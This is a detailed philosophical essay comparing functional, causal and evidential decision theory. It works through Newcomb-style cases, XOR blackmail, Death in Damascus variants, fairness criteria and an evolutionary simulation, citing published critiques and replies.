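It is odd that an agent who can see the million should use a calculation in which box B is probably empty. She believes what she sees, but she uses the calculation because the reasoning she is now going through also runs in Demon's model of her. If that reasoning ended in two-boxing, he would probably have left box B empty, and she would never have had the chance to take both boxes with the million inside. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe an agent in a similar case who acts as if she can't tell whether she is really making the observation or is only part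 of the predictor's forecast.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that she is ignoring information, since she would have taken both boxes if box B had been empty. (FDT's advice about an empty box changes if Demon's forecast depends on how she would respond to one.)

An FDT agent who sees a full box and takes only that one gives up $1,000 because of a prediction that was correct. The predictor is visibly wrong about roughly 1% of two-boxers, who find the million there and leave with $1,001,000. So this problem doesn't yet show an FDT agent accepting a loss because of a prediction she knows to be wrong.

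### Acting as if already committed

Yudkowsky and Soares defend this verdict with several arguments. One is simply that FDT agents end up with more money, and they think the arguments from precommitment and information get their force from it. The argument from precommitment goes like this:

1. Before Demon makes his forecast, a CDT or EDT agent would bind herself to one-boxing on sight of a full box if she could.
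2. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had.
3. So it is rational to one-box on sight of a full box, even without having bound oneself.

Causal decision theorists accept the first premise, as they do when box B is opaque. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that the agent would raise her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010 by binding herself. Causal decision theorists object to the second premise because, once the box is full, leaving $1,000 behind only makes her $1,000 poorer.

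Parfit had already given a general form of this reply. He discusses a theory on which each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself. On this theory, the man in the desert should make himself trustworthy if he can, because trustworthy people get lifts, but it would be irrational for him to pay the reward once he is home. Parfit sees no contradiction, since the man's aim, on this theory, is for his life to go well, and being rational is not a further aim. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz likewise counts the transparent boxes among the situations "in which it would be better to be irrational".

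Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, illustrates the reply with a robbery. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who watches him take it, sees that threats are now useless. While insane, the man also burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them is not rational, even though it results from his rational decision to take the drug.

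This example works better against Gauthier, who held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is worth having. The robber gives up because he saw the man take the drug, whether or not any manuscripts burn. FDT recommends an act that harms the agent only if someone's forecast depends on it, so it doesn't recommend burning the manuscripts.

Parfit's desert island is a harder case for FDT. Two people live there, and neither can deceive the other. The first tries to enslave the second by threatening to explode a bomb, and the second protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then the first has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Here the threats do depend on a forecast of how the victim will respond, and the lapse is in effect a predictor's error. If such lapses are rare enough and slavery is bad enough, FDT implies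 that the victim should refuse to hand over the coconut, even though he will die.

Gauthier once accepted that conclusion about his own view. He later held that people need not stick to a disposition if they know it has failed to make their lives go better. Parfit replies that the disposition might have saved the victim's life the year before. It would then have been worth having on the whole, so under the revised view he should still die over a coconut. Gauthier could instead count only dispositions that are worth having at the moment of acting, but then he could no longer defend keeping a promise he could safely break. By that standard, the hitchhiker should keep her $1,000 once she reaches the city.

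Yudkowsky and Soares add that real precommitments take foresight and can take a lot of resources, while an FDT agent gets the same benefits without them. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* lists FDT and UDT among the few theories that let an agent precommit at all, which matters in ordinary life because employers hire people they expect not to slack off. A commenter objects that this is not precommitment, because a real precommitment leaves nothing to decide later. Someone who resolved yesterday to wash the dishes today still has to decide whether to wash them. The objection seems right. An unbound agent looking at a full box still has a choice to make, and the second premise simply assumes that what she would have wanted earlier should settle it.

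### Paying not to look

The argument from the value of information starts from the standard economic claim that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off. An EDT agent facing transparent boxes expects to be worse off for seeing what is in them. Blindfolded, she would be back in the original Newcomb problem, where she takes one box and expects $990,000. If she can see, she expects $11,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold, provided that Demon's forecast takes it into account. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that something is wrong with EDT. They say that FDT agents never assign negative value to information, because they always act as they would have precommitted to act.

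This is not an argument against CDT, at least in this problem. A CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not she can see into them, so she has no reason to wear a blindfold.

An evidentialist can reasonably use Parfit's reply to defend putting on a blindfold before Demon makes his forecast. On this reply, seeing the million does not itself harm the agent. She is harmed because Demon foresaw how she would respond to it. She may therefore have good reason to make herself unable to see, just as the man with the safe had good reason to make himself unable to think, and two-boxing with her eyes open may still be rational. But an EDT agent would also pay for a blindfold after Demon has left, because wearing it would be good evidence that the box is full. Parfit's reply doesn't justify that purchase, since the blindfold can no longer affect what is in the box.

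### Whether a theory should recommend itself

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. Their argument against CDT has two premises:

1. The correct theory of rational choice would recommend that agents go on using it.
2. CDT recommends that agents stop using it for dilemmas that have not yet begun.

Soares and Fallenstein support the claim about CDT with the example of an agent who will play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of herself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Under CDT, she should turn herself into a cooperator before the copying, because the copy will inherit the change and she will get 2 instead of 1. If she misses that chance and gets another after the copying, then under CDT she should not change, even though her preferences are the same, because changing herself would no longer affect the copy.

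CDT agents who could rewrite themselves would not all end up following FDT, either. In a case that Soares and Fallenstein call Retro Blackmail, a researcher holds a copy of an AI system's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident of being paid. After he gets the code but before he decides, the system can rewrite itself to refuse payment. CDT advises against this because the researcher is studying the old code, and nothing the system does now can causally affect how that code behaves. If the system were sure that the version he is studying would decline to rewrite itself, it would even pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten.

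Some causal decision theorists accept all this. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Simon Burgess and James Joyce hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time. Parfit's position supports them. He argues that a theory of rationality can, without failing in its own terms, tell people to make themselves believe another theory if believing it would make their lives go better. The usefulness of a belief is not evidence that it is true.

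Parfit also reports the philosopher Shelly Kagan's objection to Gauthier, who had argued that the self-interest theory itself recommends switching to Gauthier's own theory. If the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two are incompatible. If the self-interest theory is false, its recommendation doesn't support Gauthier's theory. The same dilemma defeats any argument that FDT must be right because CDT agents would choose to become more like FDT agents, but not the argument above, which concludes only that CDT is wrong.

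That argument depends on whether self-recommendation is a good test, and no theory passes it in every problem. If a mind reader pays $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, any sensible theory will recommend switching to EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and claim only that FDT is stable, so far as they know, in "fair" problems, where outcomes depend on what agents do and not on which theory they follow. The test is therefore only as reliable as the account of fairness it uses. FDT as published also has trouble passing the test because of how it handles observations.

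### Does an FDT agent update?

The FDT rule, E[V | do(F = a)], contains no condition on what the agent has observed, which suggests that she doesn't update her probabilities on it. But Yudkowsky and Soares are not entirely clear about this. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, a LessWrong post, points out that their general formula for expected utility includes the agent's observations for all three theories. Their worked example with transparent boxes also includes "Obs = full" in the expression the agent maximizes. An agent who conditioned on that would value two-boxing at $1,001,000 and one-boxing at $1,000,000, so the figures they then give follow only if she doesn't condition on it.

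MacDermott and colleagues take FDT to be "updateless" and compare it with a variant that does update:

| | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both | Both | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

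In the transparent-box column, every theory that updates takes both boxes and every updateless theory takes one. Subjunctive dependence makes no difference there, since updateless CDT takes one box even though it considers only physical causation. So someone could agree with everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about calculators and twins and still take both transparent boxes. One-boxing needs a separate argument for not updating, which the precommitment argument was meant to provide.

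A second ambiguity is whether the agent chooses an action or a policy. The published rule picks a single action, the best one for the observation she has made. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version in which she chooses a policy and then takes the action it prescribes for that observation. They add that the difference matters only in certain dilemmas with several agents, none of which their paper discusses. MacDermott and colleagues warn that an agent can choose an action for her current observation without updating on it, if she keeps using her prior probabilities.

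UDT went through the same change. In Wei Dai's earlier version, an agent with observation o picks the action a that maximizes E[U | choice(o) = a]. Dai found a problem with this rule and replaced it with one in which the agent first finds the policy with the highest prior expected utility, then takes the action that policy assigns to o.

### The guard and the inmate

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a game in which the choice between actions and policies matters. Someone copies a deterministic agent and has her play a prisoner's dilemma against her twin. One of them, picked at random, is the guard and the other is the inmate. Each learns her own role, and they can't communicate. The guard always gets one unit more than the inmate would in the same position:

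| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
| Inmate defects | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

Suppose the agent learns that she is the guard. Under the published rule, she intervenes on F(guard), the output of FDT for someone who has made that observation. Her twin is running F(inmate). A function can give different outputs for different inputs, so changing F(guard) need not change F(inmate). She therefore treats her twin's choice as fixed, and defecting is better for her whatever the twin does. The inmate reasons the same way, so both defect and end up with 0 and −1 when they could have had 4 and 3.

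Even if both outputs depend on a deeper computation that the twins share, setting F(guard) with Pearl's do-operator cuts it off from that computation and leaves F(inmate) unchanged.

An agent who chose a policy before learning her role would compare these averages:

| Policy | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Cooperate in either role | 3.5 |
| Cooperate only as the inmate | 0.5 |
| Cooperate only as the guard | 0.5 |
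| Defect in either role | −0.5 |

She would commit to cooperating in either role, although the published rule prescribes something different once she knows her role. The post concludes that FDT fails the test Yudkowsky and Soares set for CDT, because an FDT agent who foresaw this game would want to follow a different theory.

The game also counts against what they say about information. If neither twin knew her role, both would run the same function on the same input, and under the published rule the twins would cooperate and average 3.5. Learning their roles lowers the average to −0.5. An FDT agent who follows the published rule would therefore pay up to 4 units to keep both twins from learning their roles, much as an EDT agent pays for a blindfold.

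In the comments, Menotim quoted the footnote about policies and observed that an FDT agent who chose policies would cooperate, so the simpler versions of FDT and UDT share both the problem and its solution. The post's author agreed and added a note saying that the argument applies to the paper's formulation but not necessarily to the one Yudkowsky and Soares prefer. The author also regretted that the paper had left such an important distinction to a footnote. With this correction, FDT no longer fails in this example, but it loses its clearest difference from UDT, since agents following either theory now choose whole policies without updating.

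Choosing policies in this way can help even when nobody has made a forecast. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a game in which Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low and may show it to Bob. She then loses p² dollars, where p is Bob's probability that the card is High. If she holds a Low card, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if she always shows Low cards, Bob will know that an unseen card is High, and she will lose a dollar on each High card, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob's probability stays at 50% and she loses 25 cents every time, so an updateless agent hides even her Low cards.

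To choose like this, Alice needs to know in advance which cards she might draw. *Embedded Agency* warns that UDT "only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations". The version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer has the same limitation, because an agent can't have a prior expected utility for her response to a situation she never considered.

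## Achieved utility as a test of decision theories

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly on the grounds that FDT agents get more of what they want out of life. They argue that if some other theory were correct, parents would have reason to hide decision theory textbooks from their children, for fear that the children would adopt the "correct" theory and do worse.

This argument from utility has two premises:

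1. In fair problems, FDT agents get at least as much utility as followers of CDT or EDT, and sometimes more.
2. If the followers of one theory get more utility in fair problems than the followers of another, it is the better theory of rational choice.

It follows that FDT is a better theory than CDT or EDT. Roughly, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have not constructed an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses, but they don't claim to have proved that none exists.

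FDT agents do better than followers of both CDT and EDT in the hitchhiker and transparent-box cases. In some other cases, they do better than followers of only one. EDT does as well as FDT in Newcomb's problem, and CDT does as well when the choice is whether to chew gum. A person could therefore do better than followers of either CDT or EDT alone by using EDT for some problems and CDT for others. Yudkowsky and Soares think FDT gets the same results with one rule, and they offer further cases against both CDT and EDT.

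### A letter about termites

Their main case against EDT is XOR blackmail, named after the logical operator "exclusive or". An agent hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. Demon, who in this case never errs and never lies, finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. He sends the letter if she has no termites and would pay, or if she has termites and would refuse. Otherwise he sends nothing. The letter explains all this, and the agent has just received it.

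An EDT agent pays because, given that the letter has arrived, paying would show that she has no termites and refusing would show that she has them. She would rather learn that she is $1,000 poorer than $1,000,000 poorer. A CDT agent refuses because paying will not affect whether she has termites.

An FDT agent also refuses, but she reasons differently. If her decision function had a different output, Demon would send the letter in different circumstances, but her house would be in the same condition. Suppose there is a 1% chance of termites. Refusing then costs her 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 on average. Paying costs the same $10,000, plus $1,000 in the 99% of cases in which she has no termites and the letter comes, for a total of $10,990. (Levinstein and Soares charge the payer $1,000 even when she has termites, although in that case she would never get the letter. The slip doesn't affect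 the verdict.)

The standard evidentialist answer to cases like the chewing gum is that an agent who notices her own craving has already learned whatever chewing the gum would tell her about her genes, so she may as well chew it. Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept this. They recommend that philosophers drop the best-known case of this kind, which involves smoking, because its statistics make little sense. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking could not correlate with anything. In the letter case, though, an EDT agent pays even if she understands perfectly how she makes decisions.

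### Appointments with Death

The main cases against CDT involve Death, the perfect predictor from the Olympus case. In Levinstein and Soares's version of Death in Damascus, the agent can only stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Escaping Death is again worth $1,000 to her.

An FDT agent reasons that Death will be wherever she goes, so she stays and saves the dollar. An EDT agent does the same.

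A CDT agent has trouble deciding. If she is sure she will stay in Damascus, she is sure that Death will be there, so fleeing looks like a way to survive. Once she is sure she will flee, staying does. James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, proposes that she treat each of these evaluations as new evidence about what she will do. Suppose she starts out 90% confident that she will stay. Staying is then worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 to her, and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. That makes her more confident that she will flee, so she recalculates. She stops when she is 50.05% confident of staying, because the two options then look equally good. According to Joyce, she may then do either. If she goes to Aleppo, she dies there and has also spent $1 on the trip.

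In a variant by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, the CDT agent loses more than a dollar. Travel is now free, but someone offers to sell her a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether she will buy it but not how it will land. Buying the coin raises her chance of survival from zero to 50%.

The CDT agent values the coin at 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. She holds fixed her probabilities for where Death is, and at least one city has at least a 50% chance of being free of him. Going there looks worth at least $500, so she declines the coin and dies. FDT and EDT agents value going to either city at $0, so they buy the coin.

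Levinstein and Soares accept that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin. They consider Death on Olympus more decisive because its result doesn't depend on how a causal decision theorist handles unstable choices. Every standard version of CDT recommends going to a city, where the agent dies with nothing, over climbing the mountain, where she would die with $500.

| | XOR blackmail | Death in Damascus | Random coin | Death on Olympus |
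|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Pays | Stays | Buys it | Climbs |
| CDT | Refuses | Stays or flees | Declines it | Goes to a city |
| FDT | Refuses | Stays | Buys it | Climbs |

Olympus is a better case for FDT than Newcomb's problem is, because even by the causal standard the CDT agent misses out on more than the FDT agent does. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can say that she took everything available to her, but the CDT agent who dies in Aleppo can't. Death was in Aleppo, so by her own reckoning she would have gained $1,000 by going to Damascus. The FDT agent on Olympus would have gained only $500 by going to a city, since Death was on the mountain.

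Schwarz is unimpressed by this use of examples. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he says that most causal decision theorists would deny that CDT gives the wrong advice in Ahmed's case, and he suspects that Ahmed would deny that EDT ever does. Schwarz himself knows of no problem in which he would reject CDT's advice.

### Whose winnings to average

Yudkowsky and Soares define achieved utility as what agents can expect to get, on average, if they face a dilemma repeatedly. This doesn't specify where a dilemma begins. The transparent boxes show why that matters. Suppose 1,000 FDT agents and 1,000 CDT agents enter the game, and Demon is right about exactly 99% of each group:

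| | FDT agents | CDT agents |
|---|---|---|
| See a full box | 990, who get $1,000,000 each | 10, who get $1,001,000 each |
| See an empty box | 10, who get $1,000 each | 990, who get $1,000 each |
| Average over all 1,000 | $990,010 | $11,000 |

If the dilemma begins when Demon makes his forecast, FDT agents do about 90 times better than CDT agents. If it begins when an agent sees a full box, CDT agents do $1,000 better. If it begins when an agent sees an empty box, both do equally well. CDT agents do at least as well as FDT agents in each row of the table but far worse overall, because an agent's theory affects which row she is likely to end up in.

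The two rankings conflict only because Demon can err. If he were infallible, no CDT agent would ever see a full box, so none could be compared with the FDT agents who do. A commenter on Schwarz's post argued in 2019 that, for this reason, almost all the situations in which CDT does better are logically impossible. Schwarz replied that he had meant predictors who are sometimes wrong.

Averaging over everyone who enters has the advantage of counting how an agent's theory affects the situations she faces, which is by far the larger effect here. But an agent who sees a full box knows which row she is in, and the average includes many people who are not in her position. Schwarz prefers to test theories across a wide range of decision problems "no matter how these problems came about", and he thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test. He admits he can't prove that his test is the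 right one.

Comparing the outcomes of people who face the same choice can mislead unless they are otherwise in the same position, as XOR blackmail shows. Among the people who get Demon's letter, EDT agents lose $1,000 each and the others lose $1,000,000 each. This difference doesn't show that paying is wise, because Demon writes only to payers whose houses are sound and refusers whose houses are not. People who see a full box are in the same position, so this objection doesn't defend FDT there. But it does mean that Yudkowsky and Soares's case against EDT also depends on averaging over everyone who enters the problem.

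In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between several measures of utility: in expectation, in practice, in fair problems, and even in worlds other than the agent's own. Abram Demski, a defender of FDT, answers that the intended measure is prior expected utility. In the transparent-box game, this amounts to the average utility of everyone who enters.

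### A lifetime of decisions

MacAskill thinks that by "achieved utility", FDT's proponents usually mean the total utility an agent would get over her whole life if she followed the theory. This measure can favor FDT even when nobody else is involved. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who values being fit at $1,000,000 and skipping a trip to the gym at $1,000. Getting fit takes a few dozen trips. A CDT agent doesn't think that going today will make her go next week, so she always skips. An FDT agent sees that next week's decision will be much like today's. She expects to go every time if she goes today, so she goes.

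Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to ask which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent to give it the highest total utility over its lifetime. He doubts that the answer is always FDT, because it depends on the world the agent will live in and what the agent cares about. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent who cares about other people. In the prisoner's dilemma, a prisoner who minds her partner's sentence as much as her own should stay silent whatever the partner does. Her silence reduces their combined sentence from eight years to two if the partner is silent, and from ten to eight if the partner confesses. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks people almost never face that problem.

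This is a reasonable answer to the engineer's question, but it doesn't settle what a selfish prisoner should do, which is what the decision theories disagree about.

### Procreation

Schwarz also describes a case, Procreation, in which FDT agents appear to lead worse lives. An agent is deciding whether to have a child. She is sure that having one would make her miserable, but she would rather be miserable than not exist. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended remaining childless, he might well have had no children, and she would not exist. FDT therefore recommends that she have the child. A CDT agent with the same father ignores this reasoning, stays childless and lives happily.

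In 2022, a commenter objected that the payoffs change with the agent's theory, because staying childless gives a CDT agent a good life but means that an FDT agent is never born. On this view, the CDT agent does better only because she has an easier problem. If each agent's father had followed the same theory as his daughter, the CDT agent's father would probably have stayed childless, and she would never have been born.

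Another commenter argued that the case is incoherent because the father had no comparable reason to have a child unless his own existence also depended on FDT's advice. Schwarz answered that the agent needs only some reason to believe that her father faced the same choice, whether or not he did.

The objection about payoffs shows that FDT does better if whole families follow one theory. But an engineer designing only the daughter has no control over which theory her father followed. He has already had his child, so the engineer should make her a CDT agent. The FDT agent considers what would happen if FDT had a different output for everyone who follows it, rather than if she alone had a different disposition. Procreation therefore shows that FDT could be the best theory for everyone to follow without being the best for a given agent to follow.

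### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes another case in which FDT agents do badly. The agent again faces a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box or both. This time Demon has tried to find out what she would do in the original Newcomb's problem. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he concluded that she would take both boxes there, and nothing if he concluded she would take only one.

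Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, including FDT agents, since Demon didn't base his decision on what they would do in this game. If he is 99% accurate, agents who would two-box in the original problem average 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. Agents who would one-box there, as FDT agents would, average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

A disposition to one-box in the original problem therefore gains an agent $979,000 each time she faces that problem and costs her $980,000 each time she faces the Revenge. She comes out ahead only if she faces the original problem at least slightly more often than the Revenge. Schwarz thinks we can't know which problem is more common without more information about the world.

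One commenter thinks Newcomb's problem is obviously more common than the Revenge. People constantly judge others' character to decide whether to trust them, which is much like Newcomb's problem, and they rarely reward others for being untrustworthy. Schwarz replies that real people care about integrity, reputation and one another, so everyday cases of trust may not have the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. The commenter still seems right about which problem is more common, but this would support FDT only in societies like ours.

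An FDT agent who expected to meet the Revenge more often could also protect herself. Demon's judgment in the Revenge depends on what the agent's decision function outputs for Newcomb's problem, so if she took those future games into account, she would two-box in Newcomb's problem too. An FDT agent who has no idea that the Revenge is coming can't do this.

### What makes a problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares have a more direct answer, because they anticipated this kind of problem. They mention a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts would two-box in Newcomb's problem, and set the case aside as unfair because she rewards agents for what they would do in a different problem.

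Schwarz doesn't see why the Revenge is any less fair than Newcomb's problem. In both, Demon favors people he believes have a certain disposition. But in Newcomb's problem, Demon rewards a disposition to act in a certain way in that very problem, so a theory's advice for the problem affects how well its followers do there. In the Revenge, a theory's followers could do badly even if it gave perfect advice about the boxes on the table. Leaving such cases out is reasonable when judging advice about a particular choice, but less reasonable when asking which theory a parent should want a child to adopt, because the child would have to live with the results of unfair problems too.

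Defining fairness precisely is harder. The outcome can't literally depend on the agent's behavior alone, since termites cause most of the losses in XOR blackmail and Demon's mistakes affect the winnings in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz also asks what "depends" means in the definition:

- **Evidential dependence:** EDT will often do better than FDT, and evidentialists will say that this is the right standard.
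- **Causal dependence:** Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't affect.
- **Dependence on the decision function:** FDT agents may well do best in many fair problems, but only a functional decision theorist has a reason to define fairness this way.

Schwarz concludes that nobody has a criterion of fairness that supports the first premise without begging the question.

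Yudkowsky and Soares point out another difficulty in a footnote. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what an agent does, not on which theory she follows. Yet an FDT agent always loses because she and the copy always act alike, while a CDT or EDT agent might win. Yudkowsky and Soares think the fair comparison is between an FDT agent in this game and a CDT agent facing a copy of a CDT agent. They don't know how to convert unfair problems into fair comparisons in general. Until someone does, the first premise is a generalization from a handful of cases that its defenders chose.

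### An evolutionary contest

Noah Topper tried to test FDT by simulation in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*. He put agents of different types into a population and had them play the same game many times to see which type would spread. In each generation, 1% of the agents reproduced, 1% died, and another 0.1% changed to a random type. Higher winnings made an agent more likely to reproduce and less likely to die.

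His first game was a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 7 | 1 |
| Agent defects | 10 | 4 |

The population of 10,000 began with equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, who stood in for CDT agents. Before each game, every player received a signal that identified the opponent's type correctly 90% of the time. The FDT agents worked out that they should cooperate if the signal indicated another FDT agent and defect otherwise. In the first generation, the FDT agents' expected payoff was 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators. The FDT agents went on to dominate the population.

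FDT agents also came to dominate when Topper started them as a small minority, though this took longer and required mutation. Without mutation, the defectors kept their lead of about nine to one. When the signal was 60% accurate or less, FDT agents never found it worthwhile to cooperate and did no better than the defectors. They began to win at about 65% accuracy.

In the second game, agents faced two transparent boxes, one with 1,000 and the other with 10,000 or nothing. With a predictor that was right 99% of the time, FDT agents could expect 9,910 per round and CDT agents 1,100. FDT agents quickly dominated. Topper then ran the game six times with random payoffs and a random accuracy above 50%. FDT agents quickly dominated in three of those runs, where the lowest accuracy was 68.9%.

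In the third game, each player picked a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two-thirds of the average pick. FDT agents assumed that every other FDT agent would pick the same number as they did. CDT agents ignored the other CDT agents when estimating the average. In a first round with equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and random guessers, the FDT agents would guess 21.05, which is exactly right, and the CDT agents would guess 23.68. The population settled at about 78% FDT agents and 22% CDT agents.

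Topper says he would rather settle the question about transparent boxes empirically than by philosophical argument. But agents in his model reproduce according to their average winnings over all rounds, whatever the boxes contain, and FDT was already ahead by that measure. The simulation shows which disposition spreads when predictors reward it, and both sides already agreed about that. A causal decision theorist who accepts that one-boxers usually leave richer would have predicted the result, and can still say that each of them left money behind.

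Other assumptions also help FDT. Topper left out EDT because of its problems and unpopularity, although EDT agents also cooperate with their twins. He left out CDT agents who care about others, the kind Schwarz would build. He concedes that the CDT agents in the guessing game are rather shallow, because they don't model one another. None of the games includes a predictor that rewards two-boxers, as Demon does in Newcomb's Revenge.

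The prisoner's dilemma in the model isn't fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. An unconditional cooperator and an FDT agent may both cooperate with the same FDT opponent, but the opponent usually cooperates only with the FDT agent, because the signal reveals each player's type rather than her choice. A simple rule such as "cooperate with those who look like you" would do as well if its followers could recognize one another, and they would need no view about decision functions to follow it.

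### Right acts and useful procedures

The second premise is that the success of a theory's followers shows how good the theory is. MacAskill objects that this confuses a criterion of rightness with a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness is a standard that makes an act right or wrong, while a decision procedure is a method that people use to choose. In chess, the standard of success is checkmate, but a player does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early, than by thinking only about checkmate. Likewise, a utilitarian can hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing and still advise people to follow simple rules like "almost never lie".

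MacAskill says that CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts, whereas the argument from utility judges procedures by what happens to the people who use them. The theories would then not be competing. He also doubts that FDT would be the best procedure. No human brain could carry out the calculations of FDT, CDT or EDT at every moment, so the best procedure for people is a collection of rough rules. Which rules are best also depends on the world. For example, in a place where people burn FDT agents at the stake, a parent should hope that her child adopts any other theory.

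Levinstein and Soares reject the idea that FDT is only a procedure. They say that FDT, like its rivals, tells an agent which acts to perform, not which algorithm to have. That makes it a genuine competitor to CDT, but it leaves a gap in the argument from utility, because people who act in a certain way can tend to do well without each of those acts being rational. For example, a chess player who follows a rule against moving her queen early will win more games, but she should break the rule if an early queen move would give checkmate.

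A functional decision theorist can answer that the chess rule is crude and a better rule would include the exception. But adding such an exception to FDT wouldn't help when the boxes are transparent. An agent who planned to one-box except on seeing a full box would rarely see one, because Demon would foresee this. This is a good reason not to be disposed to make the exception. Causal decision theorists accept that reason, but some of them judge acts separately from dispositions.

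Expected utility doesn't settle which theory is better either, because the theories disagree about how to calculate it. As MacAskill points out, a causal decision theorist thinks two-boxing has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem.

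## Degrees and kinds of predictor error

An FDT agent calculates expected utility by asking how Demon's prediction would vary with the output of her decision function. The answer depends on how often Demon errs, whom he errs about, and why. The usual story specifies only that he is right 99% of the time, which could be true of very different Demons.

### What a 99% record leaves open

A Demon who always predicts two-boxing is right 99% of the time if 99 out of every 100 players take both boxes. An FDT agent who knows that the Demon always makes this prediction also takes both, since the Demon never fills box B.

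It also matters whether a predictor's accuracy is conditional on the player's choice or on the forecast. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright (2008) discuss a predictor who is right 90% of the time, which they take to mean that if a player takes one box, there is a 90% chance that the predictor forecast one-boxing. In a footnote, they report Isaac Levi's 1975 observation that the phrase can also naturally mean that if the predictor forecast one-boxing, there is a 90% chance that the player takes one box. The second claim doesn't imply the first.

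A predictor's accuracy among players who received a given forecast can differ greatly from its accuracy among players who made a given choice. In an invented example with 1,000 players, Demon forecasts one-boxing for 10 and two-boxing for 990, and 90% of each group do as he forecast. This means 9 of the 10 and 99 of the 990 take one box. Only 9 of these 108 one-boxers, or about 8%, find the million. An FDT agent needs the accuracy for a given choice, because she wants to know what Demon would have forecast if her function had output one-boxing.

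Even the right accuracy figure may not describe an agent's own situation. If she can see that box B is full, she knows how her choice bears on the prediction. A Demon who is 99% accurate overall is certainly right about her if she takes one box and certainly wrong if she takes both. Schmidtz and Wright think averages stop mattering once she can see inside. They would take one box if all they knew was that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers roughly $100,000, but they would take both if they could see the contents. An FDT agent still uses the 99% figure, because she doesn't update on what she sees.

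### Misreadings and slips

A prediction can fail to match an act because the predictor misread the agent or because the agent did something she had not decided to do. Yudkowsky and Soares mention both possibilities but don't work out the difference between them, though their decision rule implies that there is one.

Suppose Demon reads the agent's decision function perfectly, but her hand slips 1% of the time and she takes the option she decided against. If her function outputs one-boxing, box B is certainly full, and a slip only wins her an extra $1,000. Her expected utility is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,010. The sums come out differently if Demon foresees the slips as well and forecasts what her hand will do:

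| Source of the 1% | Forecast matches act | Function outputs one-boxing | Function outputs two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demon misreads her function | 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Her hand slips and Demon doesn't foresee it | 99% | $1,000,010 | $990 |
| Her hand slips and Demon foresees it | 100% | $990,010 | $10,990 |

FDT recommends one-boxing in every row, so at 99% accuracy the source of the error makes no practical difference. The source matters when errors are common. Suppose the agent's hand slips half the time and Demon doesn't foresee the slips. His forecasts then match her acts only 50% of the time, but she should still decide on one box, because Demon foresees that decision and fills box B. If the match is instead 50% because Demon misreads her decision function half the time, box B is equally likely to be full whatever she decides, so she should take both boxes.

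A reader of *On Functional Decision Theory* asked how anyone could compare the theories if the predictor is good but not perfect. A commenter replied in 2020 that one can treat the predictor as a black box with CDT, but with FDT one has to specify why and how he falls short of perfect accuracy. This seems right, because a CDT agent two-boxes however the predictor works, while an FDT agent needs some view of how he works before she can begin her calculation.

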